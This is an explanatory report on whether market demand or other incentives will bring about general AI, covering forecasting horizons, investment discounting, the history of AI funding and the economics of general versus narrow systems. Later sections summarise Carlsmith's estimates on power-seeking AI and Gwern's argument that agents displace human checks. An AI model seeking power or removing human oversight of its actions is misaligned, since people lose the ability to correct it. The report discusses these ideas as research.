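# Will Market Demand or Other Incentives Bring About General AI? The Answer over Years, Decades and a Century

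## What is being asked, and why does the horizon matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work a person can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or flagging fraudulent payments. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build AGI. Many forecasts of their success rest partly on the claim that AGI would be so valuable that someone will keep paying for the research until it works.

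Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. General AI is possible.
2. It would be worth a great deal to whoever has it.
3. People, companies and governments pursue what is worth a great deal.
4. So somebody will build it.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made an early version of the argument in a 1993 paper for NASA. He thought people stood to gain so much from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to be first, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). An economist's version, in Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), is that people will probably create general AI agents because such agents would be useful, and that the incentive grows with each additional task people can hand over. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who rejects the argument, writes in Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not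 Inevitable* that people tell him AGI is too useful not to build, and that if one laboratory holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead.

Market demand here means what customers pay for AI products, plus what investors put in because they expect those customers. Other incentives are reasons to build AI that do not depend on sales, such as rivalry between states, military use, prestige, curiosity and a sense of mission. Thompson lists private investment and the race between the United States and China as separate reasons to expect advanced AI. The distinction matters because the two kinds of funding can stop at different times. Investors who lose faith in future customers can withdraw within months, while a government that fears a rival may keep paying through a slump.

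Step 2 concerns whoever has the system, but the company that pays to develop it may keep only part of the value, since customers and imitators take the rest. Commercial investors respond to the share the company can keep.

### Whether, when and in what form

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Alchemists had strong incentives to make gold, and patrons to support them, but they never found a method. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly qualified Vinge's argument, adding that technological development has to continue and that superintelligence has to be feasible. According to Fisher and Severini, Bostrom thought both conditions were likely to hold but not certain. A third condition is that nobody with the power to stop the work does so.

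Incentives can supply money for researchers, chips, electricity and failed experiments, which allows more attempts. More attempts do not guarantee an idea that works, or that it will come before the funds run out. Few people doubt the demand for cancer treatments, yet Fisher and Severini cite economists who found research productivity falling in that field, as in many others.

"Somebody will build it" can therefore be at least three different claims: about whether AGI ever arrives, when it arrives, or what form it takes.

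A lasting reward most directly affects whether general AI is built at all. If a company goes bankrupt or a government changes, the reward remains, and others can resume the attempt. Vinge relied on this kind of persistence. He had argued in 1983 that people could be more certain of the outcome than of the technical process that would produce it.

The date is harder to predict from incentives, because it depends on how hard the problem is as well as on how hard people try, and nobody knows how hard the problem is. People can also be slow to start trying. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses the case to argue that economic forces are weaker than people commonly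 suppose. The case more firmly supports the narrower point that penicillin did arrive, but the need for it was a poor guide to when.

A person can be confident that AI will one day replace human labour entirely and still have very little idea of the decade. In spring 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, discussed in a recorded conversation when economic growth would exceed 5 per cent a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Those estimates are old now, and Erdil had already shortened some of his. But that October the two men and Tamay Besiroglu wrote in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that AI able to replace human labour entirely will inevitably come. They allow that people can delay a technology of this kind but deny that people can forgo it.

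Customers pay to have work done, and they may not care whether one general system or many specialised ones do it. Enough narrow products could together cover much of what an office does without any of them being general. Demand for the work is therefore weaker evidence that AGI will be built than it first appears, unless a general system is the cheaper way to get the work done.

People pursue what they believe to be valuable and within reach, so the incentive to build AGI depends partly on how many people believe that incentives will produce it. Fisher and Severini say that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Losing that belief can also weaken the incentive, because investors who no longer expect AGI stop funding it.

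### What counts as AGI in late 2026

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related definitions. Some compare AI with a typical worker, others with the best human expert in virtually every cognitive task. The related term "transformative AI" is defined by AI's effects, which must be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

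The choice of threshold can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, but the gap between these medians is 69 years. AGI defined as the ability to do most cognitive work is a lower threshold than either of the survey's, since it leaves out physical labour and does not require AI to outperform humans at every task. A date for one threshold is therefore little guide to another unless the forecaster explains how to get from one to the other.

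Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. This report defines AGI by capability, but customers mostly pay once a capability is in use, and the delay can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads much faster than wiring did, but a company could still have the capability for some time before the revenue arrives, with investors covering the gap.

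These distinctions mattered little when AI was far from every threshold, but they matter a great deal in late 2026. AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars among the model's abilities. Its scores on such work are lower. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. The tests do not share a scale, so we cannot measure exactly how much better the model is at mathematics than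 at office work. But given those results, a manager could not leave it to run a workflow unchecked, as they could a competent employee.

Erdil and Barnett had offered an explanation for this pattern more than a year earlier. People are impressed by mathematics because few of them can do it, whereas most jobs depend on abilities so common that nobody remarks on them, such as carrying a plan through, noticing that circumstances have changed, and doing simple things reliably. Mathematicians account for a tiny part of the economy, and Erdil argued that automating their work would remove only one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks to faster growth. This matters for step 2 because, if most of the money is in ordinary work, a system that proves theorems but mishandles invoices has not yet earned the value that the argument assigns to general AI.

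Company announcements do not settle whether AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of Astra that he believed it met the bar, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Days earlier Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term and, at best, an irrelevant marketing one. The term has also had financial significance. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recalls that an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, which Brockman said no longer applies. If the test is whether AI can do most cognitive work, the office scores suggest that it had not passed by late 2026 but was close enough for reasonable people to disagree.

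### Three horizons

The horizon is the period the question covers. "A few years" extends to about 2030, "decades" to about 2055, and "a century" to about 2125.

Simple arithmetic shows why the period matters. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate for AGI is 3 per cent. The chance that AGI arrives within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − 0.03)^*n*. The middle column below uses that rate throughout. In the right-hand column, funding collapses in 2030 and the rate falls to 0.5 per cent, with only a small group of researchers carrying on.

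| Horizon | Chance of arrival at 3% a year throughout | Chance of arrival at 3% a year to 2030, then 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A few years (to 2030) | 11% | 11% |
| Decades (to 2055) | 59% | 22% |
| A century (to 2125) | 95% | 45% |

Even if the incentive never changes, a modest yearly chance makes AGI unlikely by 2030 but close to certain within a century. The right-hand column shows how much of that near-certainty depends on people continuing to try. Both columns assume that a workable method exists. If there is a one-in-five chance that none does, the 95 per cent falls to 76. The real yearly chance would also vary, and could rise steeply if AI takes over much of the research.

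So the answer depends on different facts at each horizon. Through 2030, it depends on whether present methods are nearly sufficient and whether investors keep spending for a few more years. Over decades, it depends on whether funding survives its slumps or returns after them. Over a century, the fortunes of particular companies hardly matter, and the open questions are whether general AI can be built and whether societies will let anyone build it.

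Researchers disagree about which of these periods deserves study. Fisher and Severini count the proper time frame for prediction among the basic disputes about AI that technical knowledge cannot resolve. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, while Bostrom has reasoned over far longer spans. Forecasters also tend to assume that investment will continue. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely makes this assumption, and they do not develop the case of a long stagnation. Whether investment will continue is a large part of the question of what incentives can bring about.

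### Who holds what

Barnett and colleagues are the clearest defenders of inevitability, and they have a commercial interest in it because they wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner instead ties the outcome to the present boom. In his 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to be able to do all remote jobs by 2027. He warned that if the current rise in spending does not produce such AI within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

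According to Barnett and colleagues' essay, many people believe or hope that incentives favour narrower products, with companies building tools that assist workers rather than replace them. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a reply to that essay, makes the weaker claim that people can influence which technologies come first. Grace argues that societies can refuse or delay even very valuable technologies and often have, and Lovely also regards AGI as a matter of human choice.

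## Who paid for general AI research before it could be sold?

For most of its history, research on general AI had no customers. Defence agencies, ministries, universities and a few rich individuals paid for it, mostly for reasons other than sales. Ordinary investors stayed away because the payoff looked distant and whoever paid for the research would probably keep little of its value.

### Why investors avoid distant payoffs

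People value money less the longer they have to wait for it, partly because they could invest the same sum in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an investor marks down money received later. At a discount rate of *r*, a payment of *V* due in *n* years is worth *V* / (1 + *r*)^*n* today. The table applies this formula to a guaranteed payment of $1 billion.

| Discount rate | Value today if paid in 5 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
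|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $863 million | $412 million | $52 million |
| 10% | $621 million | $57 million | $73,000 |
| 20% | $402 million | $4 million | $12 |

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and lose money on many of them, often look for returns of 20 per cent a year or more. A large company might require 10 per cent, and a government that borrows cheaply might require 3. At 10 per cent a year, $1 billion received in a century is worth about $73,000 today, which is less than an experienced programmer earns in a year.

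A large enough payoff can make up for a long wait. If general AI would bring its owner $10 trillion in 30 years, and an investor thinks a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of building it, that chance is worth about $5.7 billion today at an annual discount rate of 10 per cent. Discounting therefore does not rule out private funding for general AI, but it makes the funding very sensitive to when investors expect the payoff. If they come to expect it in 10 years instead of 30, its value today rises almost sevenfold at a 10 per cent rate and 38-fold at 20 per cent.

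To do sums like these, an investor must estimate the probability of success. The economist Richard Nelson, who studied research funding at RAND in the 1950s, came to think that this is often impossible. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, writes that people involved in research often "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". Two investors could therefore have assessed the same laboratory in 2010, made no arithmetic errors, and still disagreed a hundredfold about its prospects.

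### Why inventors keep so little

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its inventor can keep. Nelson argued in his 1959 paper that this share is especially low for basic research, because the results are often most useful to other researchers or to industries the funding company is not in. He expected the firms that supported basic research to be those with many kinds of products, since they had the best chance of using an unexpected result.

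*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave a more general account. Research produces information, which may cost a great deal to discover and almost nothing to copy. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what an idea is worth until they hear it, and once they have heard it they have no need to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem, and employees take what they know to their next job. In AI, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017. A year later OpenAI, whose chief scientist had come from Google, used it in the first GPT model.

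Arrow also found a bias against major inventions that would exist even if patents worked perfectly. Suppose a good costs $60 to make, and customers buy 100 − *p* units when the price is *p* dollars. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge manufacturers a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $60, customers still buy 40 units, and the inventor collects the entire gain of $400. Now suppose the invention cuts the cost to zero. The most profitable royalty is then $50, which lowers the price to $50 and raises sales to 50 units. The inventor earns $2,500, but customers also gain $450 from the lower price, which the inventor can't collect. General AI would be this kind of invention, since it would cut the cost of a great deal of work at once.

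An established monopolist has even less to gain. In the same example, a company that controlled the market before the invention would already have been making $400, so the radical invention would add only $2,100 to its profits. Established companies may also fail to see the opportunity. Nelson (1959) noted in *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of earlier research, that radio and the jet engine had needed new firms because existing ones did not recognise what the inventions could earn.

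In practice inventors keep far less than in Arrow's example, because imitators drive prices down. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in American business kept only about 2 per cent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. A company with a long lead in general AI might keep much more than this average. But if the $10 trillion above is the value to society and the laboratory keeps 2 per cent, the one-in-a-hundred chance is worth about $115 million today instead of $5.7 billion, which would pay for a small laboratory for some years but not for large data centres.

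Companies can also spend too much on research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, describes how firms crowd into a field with a large prize because each thinks its chances are at least as good as the others', and spend heavily to finish a few months before a rival. The council still concluded that markets fund some basic research but generally too little. The report's description of races became more relevant to AI once several companies thought the prize was near.

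Arrow concluded that government, or another body not governed by profit and loss, would have to make up the shortfall. He added that this had always happened to some extent, and that universities, government and private individuals did most basic research. Nelson later found this account too simple. Universities and public agencies have their own purposes and traditions, and companies' unwillingness to pay for something explains little about why these institutions do. This correction is important for the history of AI because the funders' motives affected both what they supported and when they stopped.

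### Defence money and the first cuts

The first grant was a small one from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked the foundation for $13,500 to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called artificial intelligence, and it gave them about $7,500. Their aim was already general, because they proposed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence.

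Much larger sums came from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's AI group, and it also supported groups at Stanford and Carnegie. The agency wanted better systems for military command. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office, hoped more broadly that computers would become partners in human thinking. He and his successors chose researchers they trusted and left them largely free to decide what to work on, and the funding did not depend on a product. Herbert Simon, a leading researcher at Carnegie, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

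Support for machine translation ended first. American agencies had spent about $20 million on it, largely to read Russian documents. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the agencies withdrew most of their support. Nelson had compared cost and demand to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which together determine whether an invention is profitable. The agencies needed translations as much as before, but nobody knew how to bring down the cost of producing them by machine.

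Soon afterwards, in 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. DARPA became more interested in results that it could schedule. From 1971 it paid for a five-year programme on speech understanding. One of the resulting systems could recognise about 1,000 words, but only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar. DARPA did not pay for the follow-up that researchers had hoped for.

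In Britain, the Science Research Council was the main funder of AI research, which it supported as a branch of university science. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but much less in the work meant to connect them, particularly general-purpose robots. He argued that programs that succeeded on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then cut its support sharply, leaving only a few centres of AI research in British universities.

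People in the field call such a collapse in funding an AI winter. The funders cut funding because they had become convinced that general AI was further away than researchers had told them, not because they had decided it would be useless. The American funders' own rules had also changed.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the expert-systems market

The next large payer was Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. In 1982 it began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, translate and hold a conversation. Japanese manufacturers had become very good at making the kinds of computers American firms had pioneered, and the ministry wanted Japan to lead the next generation. The project planned to use many processors to carry out logical inferences at once.

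The project's engineers built such machines, and they ran logic programs quickly. But ordinary processors improved so fast that few customers had a reason to buy special ones, and nobody had found a way to get conversation or common sense out of faster inference. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone. Japanese computer makers had shown little interest. When the ten years ended, the ministry kept funding ambitious computing through a new programme, Real World Computing, which gave more room to other methods, including neural networks.

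Fear of Japan also brought money back in Britain and the United States. Britain announced the Alvey programme in 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, with about £350 million from government and industry. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. In 1987 new managers at DARPA cut the AI work heavily because they doubted that the methods could deliver what the agency had promised.

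Private customers were meanwhile spending large sums on AI for the first time. They bought expert systems, programs that make a narrow set of decisions using rules collected from human specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts belonged in each computer order, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. By the mid-1980s companies were spending roughly $1 billion a year on AI, much of it on in-house teams. Firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research.

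The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs. Expert systems lasted longer, but many were costly to maintain because people had to revise thousands of rules whenever the business changed. They could also fail badly on cases their rules did not cover. Customers stopped paying when the savings no longer justified the upkeep. Their spending had done little for general AI, because a company that wants its orders checked has no reason to pay for a machine that can also hold a conversation.

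In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to build general AI by writing down common-sense knowledge by hand. The project began at a research consortium that American technology companies had set up partly in response to Japan. Cyc later became its own company and was still active in 2020. By then it had earned money from narrower work, including terrorism analysis for American defence agencies.

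### Who was still trying?

After the second AI winter, many researchers avoided talking about general intelligence, but scattered groups kept working on it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to count them and record their stated goals. Baum drew on technical surveys, a specialist journal, conference proceedings, online lists and web searches, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

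*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise and added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found 72 active projects. It also reclassified the original 45 so that readers could compare the two lists. Some projects appear in more than one row below because they belonged to two kinds of institution.

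| | Baum's 45 projects (2017) | Fitzgerald and colleagues' 72 projects (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 20 | 15 |
| Private companies | 11 | 39 |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 7 |
| Projects that named profit as a goal | 1 | 3 |

Most of the jump in private-company projects came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to 2017, they found that 32 such projects had already been active. The real increase over three years was therefore from 32 to 39. University projects fell from 21 to 15, often because the academic leading the project had moved on.

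Only 3 of the 72 projects named profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies. Far more said they wanted to benefit humanity (38) or advance knowledge (26). This is weak evidence about motives, because the count includes only explicit statements and a company has obvious reasons to talk about humanity on its website. Several projects planned to sell general AI as a product without describing profit as the aim. But three corporate projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal, which is harder to explain as advertising to investors.

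Fitzgerald and colleagues surveyed 72 general AI projects and put 30 in their smallest class, with around five full-time staff or fewer, and only four in the largest. Two of those four, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, tried to simulate the brain using European and Swiss public money. The others were DeepMind and OpenAI. Nine of the 72 had some military connection, mostly through grants for basic research, and the survey found no sign that any government was pursuing general AI for strategic advantage. It could not have detected a secret programme, and it left out deep-learning groups that did not say they were trying to build general AI. That exclusion matters because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, turned out to be the method that attracted the money.

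### How DeepMind and OpenAI found backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence. They had no product and did not expect one soon. Hassabis has said they needed somebody crazy enough to fund an AGI company. He and Legg approached Peter Thiel, an investor who liked improbable projects, at a conference on superintelligence, and Thiel invested. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested partly because he was worried about the dangers of AI and wanted some influence over it. Elon Musk, another early investor, told CNBC in 2014 that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return.

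Individuals could not have funded DeepMind for long. In January 2014, a few weeks after the company showed that a single learning program could play several Atari games, Google bought it for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's accounts for 2018 show a loss of £470 million, even though other companies in the same group provided its revenue. The loss was less than half of one per cent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose advertising customers were unknowingly paying for research on general AI. In 1962, Arrow had argued that private enterprise could best cope with the risk of research inside a large corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, because such a corporation acts as its own insurer.

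OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a new laboratory because he expected general AI to arrive with or without it. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

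Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that would not need to earn a financial return. The founders and their supporters, who included Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business, said they had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later disclosed that donors had given the nonprofit only about $135 million, including less than $45 million from Musk. By 2017 its leaders had decided that building general AI would take computing power costing billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought they could raise in donations.

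### The 2018 panel and what happened next

In August 2018 six technology investors discussed funding general AI at a conference in Prague, as Dan Robitzki reported in Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest In It*. Venture capitalists want a profit within five to ten years, and the panel agreed that general AI was too far off for that. Tak Lo, a partner in a start-up fund, said he liked it as an intellectual but not so much as an investor. Jakub Kotowski, who led AI work at a software company, thought the wait was too long and uncertain even for companies like Google and IBM. The panel therefore looked to governments, which could spend large sums without shareholders asking when they would see a return.

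Their argument followed directly from discounting, and it probably described most venture funds correctly. Futurism also pointed out that some of the panellists stood to gain from the conclusion, since they suggested that governments hand the money to private managers like themselves. But there was already evidence against them. Google had owned DeepMind for more than four years. The conference's organiser, GoodAI, was a private company trying to build general AI, led by a computer-game entrepreneur. It was also one of the three corporate projects in the 2020 survey that rejected profit as a goal.

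Within a year private money had arrived on a scale that the panel had thought only governments would provide. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, and capped the return for its first investors at 100 times what they put in. One of them, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, invested $50 million. In May an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He replied that it had never earned any revenue, had no plans to, and had no idea how it might. He said that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

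The cap gives a rough idea of what a purely financial investor would have had to believe. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, even a guaranteed hundredfold return is worth the original stake only if it arrives within about 25 years. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that return and otherwise nothing, it has to arrive within about 13 years. An investor who shared the panel's view of how far off general AI was would not have invested.

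Some well-informed people thought general AI was even further away. In September 2019 the economist Robin Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century off, and that from the outside the boom looked no different from earlier ones. This was a reasonable view given past booms, and investors in Lisp-machine makers would have benefited from holding it in 1986. In late 2026 a century looks far too long, because people can reasonably disagree about whether AI has already reached the threshold.

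Microsoft could expect some benefit from its investment well before general AI existed, because OpenAI agreed to use it as its exclusive cloud provider and made it the preferred partner for commercialising new AI technology. In their survey a year later, Fitzgerald and colleagues called this possibility "profit-R&D synergy", where long-term research on general AI also earns money in the short term. They thought the growing number of private companies in the field might be a sign of it, but might also reflect general excitement about AI. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering businesses access to GPT-3, a language model that could draft text, answer questions and write simple code, and charged them by usage.

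## Would buyers choose one general system over many narrow ones?

A business that wanted GPT-3 only to sort its email had to rent a model that could also write poems. Few such customers wanted generality for its own sake. They give a company a reason to build general AI only if one general system can do the tasks they need better or more cheaply than many narrow systems.

### The case for many narrow systems

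Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the market does not need a general system. He observed that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service requires every ability. Customers will keep wanting new services, and Drexler expected AI to do more and more of the work of producing them. Some AI tools would help define a task, and others would design, train and test a system to perform it. The resulting collection, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, could eventually cover all the abilities of a general agent, meaning a single system that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

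Drexler therefore found the practical incentives for building such an agent "surprisingly weak". Armies and companies compete for results, which separate services can supply. Engineers can also test each component on its own and have competing systems check one another's work. He still thought people would probably build AGI unless someone actively prevented it, because many want to and advanced AI services would make it easier.

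Drexler's argument is more about what form general ability will take than whether it will arrive. He writes that the "C" in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. If AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work, a comprehensive set of services behind a single interface would qualify. Demand would then fail to produce AGI only if developers stopped well before the set was comprehensive, because the remaining tasks were not worth automating.

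Some investors make this more modest kind of case. Air Street Press' *Alchemy doesn't scale* argues that a powerful general model would be expensive to build and run, and would be overpriced and overpowered for many companies, like a Ferrari for someone who drives in a crowded city. Nvidia once tried to sell a chip with excellent graphics for phones and tablets, but its rivals offered lower prices and longer battery life, and it left the market. The venture capitalist Phin Barnes thinks the market for AGI is surprisingly small. *The Real Value of AI Isn't General Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) points out that a manufacturer does not need the system that controls its robot arms to write poetry. Both pieces come from people who invest in start-ups, which can seldom afford to train the largest models.

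Another reason to prefer a narrow product is that it is easier to test. The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* observes that a developer can write thorough tests for software that does a few things, but that it is much less clear how to test a system that is supposed to do anything. This matters most to buyers such as hospitals, which must satisfy a regulator before they can use a product.

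One weakness of the Ferrari comparison is that a second Ferrari costs nearly as much to make as the first, whereas a developer can copy a trained model almost for free. Customers can therefore share the cost of abilities each of them rarely uses. The comparison works better for running costs, which the developer incurs every time somebody uses the model.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

An example with invented numbers shows how these two kinds of cost pull against each other. Suppose a general system costs $10 billion to build and 3 cents each time somebody uses it. A narrow system costs $50 million to build and 1 cent a use, but it performs only one type of task. People use AI for each type of task 1 billion times. For *n* types of task, the total costs in millions of dollars are:

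- one general system: 10,000 + 30*n*
- a narrow system for each task: 50*n* + 10*n* = 60*n*

The two are equal when *n* is about 333. With more types of task than that, the general system is cheaper overall, even though each use costs three times as much.

The result also depends on how often people perform each task. Once the general system exists, a narrow replacement for one task saves 2 cents a use, so it repays its $50 million after 2.5 billion uses. The table shows how the break-even point changes if every type of task has the same volume.

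| Uses of each type of task | General system is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 208 types of task |
| 1 billion | 333 types of task |
| 2 billion | 1,000 types of task |
| 2.5 billion or more | Never |

Tasks vary enormously in volume, so the cheapest arrangement is usually a mix of narrow and general systems. Filtering spam and checking card payments are common enough to justify their own systems. A general system has the advantage in tasks that are individually rare but numerous together, such as reconciling two badly designed spreadsheets or answering an odd letter from a supplier. Nobody would spend $50 million on a tool for either. Much office work consists of tasks like these, so the market most favours general systems for work that resembles an ordinary job.

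Narrow systems could win more of this part of the market if they became much cheaper to build, as Drexler expected them to with automated development. A narrow system that cost $1 million to build would pay for itself after 50 million uses. Developers can already cut the cost by fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training on examples of one task. But the existing model is usually a general one, so someone has to pay for general training before the narrow system can be built this cheaply.

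Falling running costs favour the general system. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers charge for language models, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. If both running costs in the example fell by 90%, the narrow system would save only 0.2 cents a use and would need 25 billion uses to repay its $50 million. Customers have less reason to avoid an overpowered model when the extra power costs a fraction of a cent. Newer models use more tokens on each task, which offsets some of the fall in price.

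The example assumes that both kinds of system do the work equally well, and that the developer of the general one can recover its $10 billion before rivals copy it.

### Acting without waiting for a person

A general system may also be able to finish a job without human help. The independent researcher Gwern distinguishes between tool AIs, which give people information, and agent AIs, which act on it. Either kind can be narrow or general. An automated trading program is a narrow agent, while a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool. The two distinctions are still connected, because a person using several narrow tools often supplies the generality they lack, by noticing exceptions and carrying results from one program to the next. A system that replaces that person has to do these things itself.

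Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases its economic argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *f* of a process *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If a human check takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As AI improves, people account for more of the remaining delay, and their employer gains more by removing them. Something similar happened in computer-assisted chess. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

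Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult other software. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument leaves out the harm from mistakes an agent makes while gaining that experience. A bank, for example, may accept a slower process in which a person can catch a payment to the wrong account. Gwern thinks regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but that there will always be pressure to use them.

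In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely such incentives are. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to foresee what gaining or losing power would do. He gave a 65 per cent chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance, if so, that people would have strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is therefore 52 per cent.

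He had three reasons for the 80 per cent, and put the most weight on the first:

1. Planning and a broad understanding of the world are useful for many valuable tasks, such as running a business or designing experiments.
2. With the available techniques, the cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one system that plans and understands the world, and then adapt it to each of them.
3. These abilities may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not developers want them.

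The remaining 20 per cent mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will be enough. Carlsmith was wary of assuming that AI needs the same abilities as people to do the same work, since that assumption has often been wrong. Self-driving cars, for instance, managed with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected.

The 80 per cent covers more than the chance that buyers will prefer one general system, because Carlsmith's definition lets many smaller programs count together as one. He imagines automating a chief executive's job with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that judges whether they are legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into smaller jobs. He also counts incentives that do not come from buyers' preferences. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables,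 he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

Companies have since set out to build systems that plan and act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to ordinary business reasons, including that users want such systems. Carlsmith's first reason now looks stronger than it did when he published his estimates in 2021, at least for planning.

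### What replacing people could be worth

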